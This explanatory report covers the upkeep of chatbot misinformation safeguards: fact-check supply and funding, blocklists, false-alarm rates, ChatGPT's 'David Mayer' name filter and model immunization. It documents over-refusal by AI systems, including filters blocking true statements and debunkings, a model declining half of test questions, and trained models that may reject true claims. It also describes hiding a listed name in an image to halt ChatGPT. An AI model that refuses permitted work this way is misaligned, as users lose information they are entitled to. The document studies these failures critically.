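First, someone has to notice the claim. During the campaign for the 2024 UK election, the British charity Full Fact spent more than 450 hours monitoring what people were saying, and its software analysed 136 million words of articles, transcripts and social media posts. This work produced about 217 verdicts, according to Full Fact (2026). Fact-checkers pass over most of what they see. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that they look for claims that are checkable, that they have the evidence and staff to check, and that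 are spreading widely.

Checking a claim takes time. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian team, did it. The director approved the claim, and a researcher then gathered evidence from experts and sometimes from the person who had made the claim. A senior fact-checker looked for anything the researcher had missed, the two revised the draft, and the whole team discussed the verdict. NYU Tandon's *True or false*, a summary of interviews with professional fact-checkers, describes this kind of work as largely manual and much slower than producing misinformation.

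The correction also needs careful wording. Full Fact finds that people misuse genuine information more often than they make things up, for instance by quoting a real statistic without saying which period it covers. A blocklist entry for that statistic has to explain what is missing, because labelling it false would stop the chatbot from giving a correct figure.

Keeping a list current also takes translation. *Lost in translation* (2023) analysed over 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that a third of the claims checked more than once appeared in several languages. The claims also changed gradually over time, and changed more between languages than within one. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) describes a claim that fact-checkers in Turkey and Brazil debunked again in September and December, after others had already done so. The paper suggests that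 language was the reason, because each debunking was in a different one. A shared catalogue with good translations could have saved some of that work.

A finished entry then has to reach the chatbot. A developer with its own blocklist can add the entry directly, but most fact-checkers publish an article and hope search engines and chatbots find it. Google used to display fact-checks in its search results, and reported in 2024 that it had done so over 120 million times in six months in the EU alone. It phased the feature out in June 2025, saying people didn't commonly use it.

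Finally, someone has to review the entry and eventually retire it. Full Fact says that false claims about unemployment and hospital waiting lists keep coming back whatever it does. The official figures change too, so a correction can go out of date while the claim it corrects is still false. As the Covid example shows, it is risky to retire an entry because nobody has repeated the claim lately, since the claim may soon turn up in another country.

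### How many entries need reviewing

A simple rule gives the size of the list once it has settled down:

live entries = new entries per day × average number of days each stays relevant

If a team adds 20 entries a day and each stays relevant for two years, the list grows to 20 × 730 = 14,600 entries. After that, the team adds and retires 20 entries a day and has to keep all 14,600 under review.

Reviewing existing entries can easily become a larger job than adding new ones. If the team reviews every entry once every 90 days, it has to review about 162 a day, eight times the number it adds. At 15 minutes each, that would keep five people busy full time.

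Individual entries can differ greatly from the average. Suppose half the new entries stay relevant for a month and the other half for four years. The list would hold about 300 short-lived entries and 14,600 long-lived ones. The team could give a rumour about yesterday's storm an expiry date and save its reviewing time for long-lived claims whose facts might change.

Twenty fact-checks a day is a lot for one organisation. Full Fact published just over 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or about two a day. According to Full Fact's *Funding*, its income that year was £3,054,478, or about £4,000 per piece. A fact-check probably costs less than that, because the income also pays for software and campaigning. But even at £1,000 each, 20 a day would cost about £7 million a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, but few fact-checking organisations could.

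### Does a published correction reach a chatbot?

In February 2026 Full Fact began testing chatbots' answers about a claim before and after publishing a fact-check of it. A reporter writes a neutral question that a reader might ask and puts it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. After the article comes out, Full Fact asks again. In the first five months, it identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Some of the 39 involved several models making mistakes about the same claim.

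Some errors disappeared after publication. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model had described a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, but all three later gave the correct answer. Grok and a Gemini model also cited Full Fact's articles when debunking claims they had previously got wrong.

Other errors persisted. Two Gemini models kept saying that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission was real. Grok first claimed that Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check, it dropped that claim but said that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York, which was false but would have been true a year earlier.

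OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API (a way for other software to connect to a model), which isn't how most people use ChatGPT. It also said that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. That matters a lot because 27 of the 33 errors before publication were about pictures or videos, and a chatbot that can't open a link may be guessing.

Google made a similar complaint about the API and said that the Gemini models were out of date. Two of the three were from an older generation, but the newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made mistakes. Google also said that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But it ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks were already online, so they don't show whether the website would have debunked the claims earlier. X didn't reply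 to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

The trial has other limits. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. A chatbot may also improve because other news outlets covered the story, or because its answers vary. To separate these causes, Full Fact could delay some of its articles at random and compare the chatbots' answers.

The trial tests whether a published correction reaches a model, not whether a blocklist works. With a blocklist, the developer adds the correction to the system and a matcher checks for it every time. The chatbots in the trial had to find the article, identify it as relevant, and favour it over whatever else they found.

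*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already checked. Web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. Accuracy more than tripled on average, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. This was a favourable test, like NewsGuard's, because the claims and the database came from the same fact-checker. But it suggests that developers could get much more out of existing fact-checks by giving them directly to models.

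The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), which surveyed fact-checking organisations in 71 countries, found that only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company. Another 14.6% blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so some corrections may never reach a model.

### Who pays for fact-checks?

The supply of new entries depends on a fairly small number of organisations with insecure funding. Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026 in the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census*, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The total is still more than twice that at the end of 2016.

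Fact-checkers also published about 6% fewer articles in the part of 2025 covered by the previous year's count than in the same period of 2024, as Ryan (2025) reported in *2025 census*. The total was about 38,000, or at least 220 a day worldwide, which would still be plenty for a large blocklist if someone combined the articles and removed the duplicates.

Technology companies fund a lot of fact-checking. The organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey got an average of 46.2% of their 2025 revenue from grants and 34.3% from Meta, down from 45.5% from Meta a year earlier. Meta pays fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms, but it ended this programme in the United States in 2025 and now runs it only in other countries. Three-quarters of the organisations had budgets under $500,000, and about the same share described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis.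 More than a third had cut staff.

Funding for fact-checking can fall quickly. Full Fact received £2.9 million in 2024, more than £1 million of it from Google or from funds that Google supports. In October 2025 it announced that Google had ended all of this support, either by cutting it or by not renewing it. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that the charity then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and is probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year ago. It has since won a £400,000 grant to build a test of chatbots' accuracy, so some of its new money is for measuring false statements rather than correcting them.

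Meta is also testing user-written Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board has urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta says the notes already appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checks used to, but the two seem to cover different claims. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found a note on only 3% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, which has run its version for longer, the figure was 20.5%. A catalogue that relied on notes would therefore miss most of what AFP debunks. Notes also depend on fact-checkers, since about a third of those on X use a fact-check as a main source.

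The 437 fact-checking projects work in 70 languages, and 60.6% of the organisations surveyed publish in more than one. More than half use AI to translate, although 36.5% complain that AI tools offer poor support for languages other than English. In a small language, fact-checking may depend entirely on one or two funders. Francisco (2026) reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* that Meta was the main source of revenue for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center.

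Fact-checking organisations are also covering fewer subjects on average. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025, and the share fell for every other topic in the survey. A developer who relies on published fact-checks could therefore end up with a list that covers some subjects less well, even if people spread as many false claims about them as before.

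### The upkeep of learned safeguards

A learned safeguard doesn't need an entry for every claim, but it does need retraining, newly labelled examples and repeated tests. Malware detectors lost much of their accuracy within a few years, and detectors in other fields have had similar problems. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods without retraining. The best retrained version scored only 0.22 in the last period. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors for the web addresses that malware generates automatically. Those trained on 2023 data started with few errors but got worse quickly over the next year or two, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. Fraudsters and malware writers try to avoid detection, so a detector for ordinary chatbot mistakes might last longer.

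Raza and colleagues propose immunizing models by training them on corrected falsehoods, and they expect the models to need "booster" updates when new false claims appear. They leave open how often boosters would be needed, and whether each would take a small additional round of training or a full repeat of the fine-tuning. They also concede that new misinformation appears faster than anyone can collect it, so boosters could never cover all of it.

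Boosters would use the same fact-checks as a blocklist, so a shortage of fact-checkers would hurt both. Fact-checks also provide few examples of true claims. Only 8% of the verdicts in the FACTors dataset were true, and the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024, according to *Fact-check?*. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no and rated 73.7% of the claims true. A detector trained on fact-checks alone could score well by calling nearly everything false, so its developers have to find true examples elsewhere, preferably about the same subjects.

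Each update also needs a new test. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) trains misinformation detectors on dated news articles and tests them on later ones. A developer who repeats such a test every few months needs a steady supply of newly checked claims and has to keep some of them out of training. The developer also has to repeat the old tests, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to get right.

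When a fact changes, a blocklist is easier to fix than a trained model. After Sweden joined NATO, for example, a developer could delete a blocklist entry that treated its membership as false, and the outdated correction would disappear within minutes. A model trained on the same correction might keep repeating it until someone retrained the model. The developer therefore has to review old training examples as well as old blocklist entries.

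A probe might reduce this work by finding outdated facts that nobody has listed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model was relying on a fact that had changed since the model was trained. On six models, the probes had AUROC scores between 0.83 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen outdated fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. A developer could use such a probe to decide which answers to check against a current source.

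### Which costs grow with the number of claims?

| Task | Blocklist | Learned safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Checking new claims | Grows with every claim listed | Can use a sample |
| Translating | Grows with claims and languages | Needs examples in each language |
| Reviewing old claims | Grows with live entries | Grows with training examples |
| Installing an update | Small cost per entry | One round of training, however many claims it includes |
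| Testing an update | New entries and a sample of harmless statements | The full set of tests |
| Checking the chatbot's answers | Grows with use | Grows with use for a detector, no extra step for a trained model |

The work of keeping a blocklist current depends mainly on the number of new claims, since extra copies of old ones add almost no work. At 20 new entries a day, a team has to check about 600 claims a month. At 200 a day, it would have to check 6,000 a month and would eventually have 146,000 live entries to review.

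A learned detector could keep the same labelling budget as the number of claims grew. The malware detector that Kamol and colleagues retrained every month used at most 400 new labels each time, however many new apps appeared. With ten times as many claims, though, 400 labels might represent them less well, and accuracy could fall. For a few dozen dangerous claims that rarely change, a list would probably take less work, since one person could review them all in a day or two without retraining anything.

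## How often do safeguards block something true?

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't output the name David Mayer. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) described how ChatGPT, when asked who he was, began an answer, deleted it partway through and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". Five other names triggered the same response, and at least two belonged to people whom ChatGPT had defamed. The filter blocked true sentences about those people as well as false ones.

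### ChatGPT's name filter

The list probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. He threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that they resolved the dispute in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. But the filter blocked everything about him. *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, on the technology blog Techdirt, recalls that a reader noticed ChatGPT breaking down at his name about a month after he threatened to sue.

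| Name | Who he is | Known dispute over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | False claim that he had been in prison |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Invented accusation of sexual harassment |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about getting his data deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None |
| David Faber | American news anchor | None |
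| David Mayer | Many people | None |

OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the names, and its choices don't look consistent. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had sued OpenAI over a false claim that he had embezzled money, but his name caused no error when Ars Technica tried it.

The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers as well as users' prompts. Typing a listed name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat, although that prompt didn't contain the name.

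The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT app. OpenAI hadn't necessarily corrected the model, and a product built on the API could presumably still have repeated the false claim about Hood.

Anyone who shared a listed name had the same problem. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, one user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the app then would not acknowledge the name.

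The filter also let pranksters and attackers stop ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user might not have known why. A website's owner could add a listed name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it unblocked the name in early December. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reported that the names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still stopped the app at that point. The AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 855*, lists no later outcome, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI still uses the filter.

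A different blocklist, a terrorist watch list, had already caused trouble for one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on the list had used his name as an alias, and the professor had problems with travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI wouldn't say whether this had anything to do with ChatGPT's filter.

### Why most alarms can be false

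Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if falsehoods are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

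The same reasoning gives the precision of a falsehood detector, the chance that a flagged statement is false. P(false) is the base rate of falsehoods, P(flag | false) is the share of falsehoods the detector flags, and P(flag | true) is the false positive rate.

1. The chance that a statement is both false and flagged is P(false) × P(flag | false). It is also P(flag) × P(false | flag).
2. Setting these equal and dividing by P(flag) gives Bayes' rule: P(false | flag) = P(false) × P(flag | false) ÷ P(flag).
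3. Every flagged statement is either false or true, so P(flag) = P(false) × P(flag | false) + P(true) × P(flag | true).
4. Substituting this into Bayes' rule gives the precision:

precision = P(false) × P(flag | false) ÷ [P(false) × P(flag | false) + P(true) × P(flag | true)]

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 1% are false. A detector flags 90% of the false answers and 2% of the true ones.

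| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True answers | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flagged answers are false, so the precision is 31%. Catching all 10,000 false answers would raise it to only 34%. But lowering the false positive rate from 2% to 0.05% would leave 495 false alarms and raise the precision to about 95%.

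The base rate matters just as much. The table below keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Share of answers that are false | Precision with 2% false positives | Precision with 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 31% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 64% |

As a chatbot becomes more accurate, a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be false. A developer who replaces the model should measure the detector's precision again, even if the detector has not changed.

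A detector that checks each statement separately is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long answer. At a 2% false positive rate, an answer containing 20 true statements has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. At a 0.05% rate, the chance is about 1%.

Axelsson was writing about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, where the base rate is far lower. He imagined a small network that records a million log entries a day, with two attempted break-ins that affect ten entries each. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those entries and only one in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless entries, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Axelsson thought that an operator who received so many false alarms would stop paying attention to them. He had no experiments on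 network security to draw on, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

### Narrow lists and broad detectors

A narrow blocklist can be more precise than a broad detector. Suppose a blocklist catches 5% of the 10,000 falsehoods and flags one true answer in 100,000. It produces 500 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so its precision is 98%. The broad detector described above catches 18 times as many falsehoods but also flags 19,800 true answers.

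Which safeguard is better depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If the system deletes it, the broad detector removes 2.2 true answers for every false one. That is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 2.2 times as much harm as a missing true one, which may well be the case for drug doses but probably not for football scores. If the system only attaches a warning, each false alarm does less harm, but users may learn to ignore the warnings.

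Axelsson compared his target of one false alarm per 100,000 events with the results of three earlier studies. The detectors that flagged anything unusual had false positive rates at least ten times his target. The best signature-based detector came close to the target, but so did two systems that learned from records of system calls. The studies used different data, and Axelsson was unsure whether the good results would hold up in ordinary use. The results give some support to narrow signatures but don't show that every learned detector raises too many false alarms.

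A blocklist that uses exact matching can still block too much if its entries are broad. ChatGPT's filter apparently needed no learned judgement to block "David Mayer", but the name isn't a false claim, and nearly every sentence that contains it is harmless. Similarly, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts in 1996 because the town's name contains an obscene word.

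Instead of Hood's name, the blocklist could have contained the false claim that he went to prison for bribery. ChatGPT could then have described his work as a whistleblower and mayor. But blocking the claim would have required recognising it in many wordings and distinguishing it from a denial, whereas a name is easy to find. Techdirt argues that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats but isn't sustainable or scalable.

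A gentler alternative is to put the names in the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation and ask the model not to mention those people. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) warns that this wouldn't be foolproof either and might stop the model from giving useful information about people.

### True statements that resemble false ones

A blocklist is most likely to raise false alarms on harmless sentences that resemble an entry. For example, if the list contains "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and the matcher checks both prompts and answers, it could block a user who asks whether the claim is true, or an answer that explains it is false.

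| Harmless text | Exact string | Match by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking: "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." | Flags it | Probably flags it |
| Quotation: "My grandmother used to say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." | Flags it | Probably flags it |
| Fiction: "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the old wizard warned." | Flags it | Probably flags it |
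| Question: "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" | Misses it | Probably flags it |

Debunkings are the worst true statements to block, because the developer wants the chatbot to write them. A chatbot that blocks certain names can't explain that a rumour about a listed person is false. Ars Technica pointed out that ChatGPT probably couldn't answer questions about the Ars Technica article on its name filter, because the article contained the blocked names.

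Quotations and fiction can contain a false claim without presenting it as true. A historian may want to know what a propaganda leaflet said, and a novelist may need a character who lies. To allow these uses, the matcher has to identify who is making the claim, which may require processing the surrounding sentences. Those sentences may also be needed to identify whom the claim is about, since "He went to prison for bribery" could be a false statement about Hood or a true one about somebody else.

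A system that checks prompts can block someone who is asking whether a rumour is true. That person may already believe the rumour, and an error message could look like a cover-up. 404 Media reported five threads about the blocked name "David Mayer" on Reddit's conspiracy forum. NewsGuard's system avoided this problem by supplying a debunking when it detected a claim in the prompt.

A blocklist that identifies people by name alone can block true statements about others who share a listed name. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that developers need ways to tell people with the same name apart. An entry could include a job, a country and a date of birth, but many sentences mention none of these. The matcher would then have to either let the sentence through or risk blocking a true statement about someone else.

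Outdated blocklist entries can block true statements even when the matcher works perfectly. A list containing "Sweden is a member of NATO" would have kept blocking that sentence after Sweden joined, until someone deleted the entry.

### The cost of a looser matcher

A developer can catch more rewordings by accepting weaker matches, but more harmless sentences will match too. Here are some made-up results for a million answers, 1,000 of which repeat a listed falsehood.

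| Matcher | Falsehoods caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| Medium | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| Loose | 950 | 9,500 | 9% |

Moving from strict to medium catches 300 more falsehoods and adds 750 false alarms, or 2.5 for each extra falsehood caught. Moving from medium to loose catches only 150 more and adds 8,700 false alarms, or 58 for each. A developer should look at this ratio for each step as well as the overall precision, because catching the last few falsehoods can add the most false alarms per catch.

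Axelsson describes the same choice for the signatures that identify network attacks. A more general signature detects more variations of an attack but raises more false alarms. His example is a rule that anything with a large red nose is a clown, which finds every clown but also misidentifies Rudolph the reindeer as one.

A better matcher can catch more falsehoods while blocking fewer true statements. One that recognises denials, for instance, could catch more rewordings of a myth without blocking its corrections. Flagging half of all sentences at random would catch half of the falsehoods and wrongly flag half of the true statements, so a useful matcher has to do better than that.

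### How to measure false alarms

A test that uses only false claims can't measure a false positive rate. NewsGuard's test of its two lists, for example, consisted of 30 prompts about Russian false claims. The result shows how the system handles those claims but not how often it would "correct" something true.

A developer needs thousands of true statements to show that a safeguard's false positive rate is very low. If the safeguard flags none of roughly 6,000 true statements, the developer can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.05%, because a safeguard with a rate of 0.05% would have only about a 5% chance of flagging none. A developer who trains a model to reject listed falsehoods needs to test it on true claims too.

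The statements also have to resemble what the chatbot writes, because random facts from an encyclopedia would include few debunkings. If 1% of a chatbot's true answers are debunkings and the matcher flags half of them, the false positive rate is at least 0.5%, ten times the target.

Axelsson noticed a related weakness in a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new, but their false alarms didn't increase. Axelsson suspected that false alarms stayed level because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. A detector of falsehoods could likewise look reliable when tested on familiar subjects, and then flag true statements about a new medicine or a newly elected government.

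Learned safeguards in neighbouring fields can also block text they should allow. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a trained model that finds personal data in text so that software can remove it. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) warns that, when the context is ambiguous, the filter can remove the names of public entities and places, and even common nouns. It can also miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so it may protect some groups of people less than others, and an average error rate could hide large differences between them. These errors concern privacy rather than truth, but they show that replacing a list of names with a trained model doesn't eliminate false positives.

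A model trained to decline when uncertain can also decline too often. In the AA-Omniscience test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon declined or only partly answered about half the questions. Some of the answers it withheld might have been right. The hallucination rate doesn't show how many, but a tester could estimate this by asking those questions again and requiring a guess. If most guesses were wrong, the model was right to decline.

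### Who decides what is false?

These calculations assume that someone can tell which statements are true. That is easy for the claim that Hood went to prison, but harder for "Raising the minimum wage costs jobs". Economists disagree about that claim, and the answer may depend on the size of the increase, the place and the period. Whoever puts the sentence on a blocklist treats a disputed judgement as settled. If the system then deletes the sentence without notice, users may never learn that anyone made that judgement.

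People on ChatGPT's list had little chance to object. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, writes that OpenAI never contacted him about the invented harassment accusation or the block. ChatGPT had cited a non-existent Washington Post article about a trip to Alaska that never happened. Turley thinks OpenAI dealt with the error by erasing him instead of the false story. He doesn't think the company was retaliating against him, but he worries that it has little reason to correct such blocks when it faces no liability for them. He asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known", which has no established precedent in American law.

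Zittrain said he hadn't asked for a block and didn't know why his name caused one. OpenAI told The New York Times that it didn't comment on individual cases. OpenAI's privacy explanation could make sense for someone who had asked the company to remove their data, but it doesn't explain Zittrain's case.

In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading certain false claims about two publishers in its AI-written search summaries, Techdirt reported. The summaries had associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to the court, the AI had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the sources it linked to. The publishers went to court after Google failed to respond appropriately to a formal demand to stop.

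The injunction targets particular claims, so Google can keep writing about the publishers. Both sides can also read and challenge the judgment. But few people can afford a lawsuit over a chatbot's mistake, and a court can't rule on thousands of claims a day. If only those who threaten to sue get corrections, the blocklist will mostly protect people with lawyers.

Supporters of lists can reply that a list can at least be inspected. A developer can publish each entry with its evidence, its date and a way to appeal. If a claim is disputed, the developer can remove the entry or show users the evidence on both sides instead of blocking an answer. But publishing entries can draw attention to someone who asked for privacy and help propagandists find gaps in the list. An independent auditor could inspect the sensitive entries without making them public.

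OpenAI kept ChatGPT's list secret, but users reconstructed part of it within days. A listed name always stopped the app, so one prompt was enough to test a guess. 404 Media tried several journalists' names, and ChatGPT responded to them normally. This method finds only the names that somebody thinks to try, so nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that the list had only six names.

Judgements inside a trained model are harder to examine than entries on a blocklist. Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to do the same for Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The test covered political criticism rather than factual accuracy, but in either case an auditor can't tell from the refusals alone whether they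 came from a deliberate rule, a pattern in the training text or something else. If the developer had used a list of protected leaders, an auditor with access to it could read the names and ask why each was there. With a trained model, the auditor has to test one leader after another, in different wordings, and repeat the tests for each new version.

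## Does training on listed falsehoods teach a model to reject new ones?

Training on listed falsehoods probably helps a model reject some new ones, but the main experiment on this doesn't show whether the model judges claims better or just rejects more of them. In that experiment, Raza and colleagues tested a method they call model immunization. They first proposed it in May 2025, and the January 2026 revision of their paper reports tests on four models.

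### How model immunization works

Immunization fine-tunes a model mostly on ordinary questions with true answers. The remaining examples are false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. The training rewards the model for correcting or rejecting these claims and penalises it for agreeing with them.

The name comes from vaccines, which prepare the immune system with a weakened germ. Psychologists have a similar theory that people may resist a misleading argument better if they have already seen a weak version of it.

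A vaccine works because the next germ resembles the one in the vaccine. New falsehoods would also have to resemble the old ones in some way, and Raza and colleagues think the resemblance is in the language. They list six patterns that are common in misinformation:

- vague attributions, such as "some experts believe"
- questions that assume something false, such as when the government admitted a cover-up
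- invented citations
- emotional language
- treating a fringe view as equal to the scientific consensus
- hinting that one event caused another because it happened first

This theory has the same weakness as detectors that rely on style. Accurate articles also contain phrases like "some experts believe", and a plain sentence such as "Mount Everest is 8,489 metres high" is false without using any of the patterns. (The mountain is about 8,849 metres high.)

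A model might reject a false claim that wasn't in its fine-tuning for other reasons. It may have learned the relevant facts in pretraining and become more willing to contradict the user, or it may have become more likely to reject any claim, true or false.

Raza and colleagues recommend that false claims make up 5 to 10% of the training text. They want developers to cover many subjects, languages and styles, and to store the false claims separately so that none enter the ordinary training data as facts. The claims need labels marking them as false, because a model trained on them without labels could learn the falsehoods.

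### Results on four small models

Raza and colleagues used 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers such as PolitiFact, Health Feedback and Snopes. They added 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, so false claims made up 5% of the examples. They then fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took only about two hours per model on one graphics processor.

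They tested each model on TruthfulQA's 817 questions and on 200 false claims left out of training. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after | New false claims rejected, before | New false claims rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 55.8 | 47.5 | 79.0 |
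| Llama-3-8B | 44.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 40.1 | 52.5 | 45.8 | 76.0 |

Every model improved on both tests, and the gains are too large to be due to chance. Mistral-7B, for example, rejected 63 more of the 200 claims than before. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point on average.

Some of the 200 test claims, though left out of training, could be variants of claims the model had already seen. Fact-checkers often check several versions of the same claim, and the test claims may well have come from the same fact-checkers as the training claims. A blocklist with a good matcher would catch such variants too. To identify them, a researcher could run a claim matcher on the test claims, with the 1,611 training claims as its catalogue. Only claims that the matcher missed and the model rejected would be evidence that training does more than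 a blocklist.

Raza and colleagues also varied the share of false claims in Mistral-7B's training:

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. From 10% to 20%, the model rejected three more of the 200 false claims (1.5 percentage points), but did slightly worse on TruthfulQA and lost almost two points on MMLU. The model might have become more likely to reject any claim without becoming more accurate, but a difference of three claims is weak evidence for this.

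### Would the models also reject true claims?

Before the training, the four models failed to reject 54.2% of the false claims on average. Afterwards they failed to reject 24.0%, a reduction of about 56%. Raza and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected true claims, so part of the improvement could come from the models rejecting more claims in general, whether true or false.

Suppose the models had wrongly rejected 10% of true claims before the training. If they learned to judge claims better, that figure might stay at 10%. If they only learned to reject 56% of whatever they used to let through, it would rise to about 60%:

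| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 10% (assumed) |
| After, with better judgement | 76% | 10% |
| After, with a habit of rejecting | 76% | 60% |

The published test would give the same result in both cases, although a chatbot that rejected 60% of true claims would be useless.

The fact-checked claims in the training data were all false, while the truthful examples were reading-comprehension questions. A model could therefore do well in training by answering questions and rejecting claims, without considering whether any claim was true. Raza and colleagues describe immunization as training a way of responding, not as teaching a model to classify statements as true or false.

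The TruthfulQA scores are some evidence against this simple shortcut, because they rose by 12 points even though the benchmark consists of questions, which the model had learned to answer. But many of those questions are about myths, so a model that had become more sceptical in general would also do better. The stable MMLU scores also provide little evidence, because a multiple-choice question gives the model nothing to reject.

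A better test would be easy to run because the political claims came from LIAR, a dataset of PolitiFact verdicts that also includes claims rated true. The researchers could give the models 200 of the claims rated true and count how many they reject. They could also add true claims to the training data, each with a confirmation, so that the models couldn't rely on the format.

Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, even for educational purposes. They leave this problem to future work.

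### From health to politics and science

In another experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model only on false health claims. It then rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 61.8% about politics and 68.5% about science. The average for politics and science was 65.2%, 19 points lower than for health.

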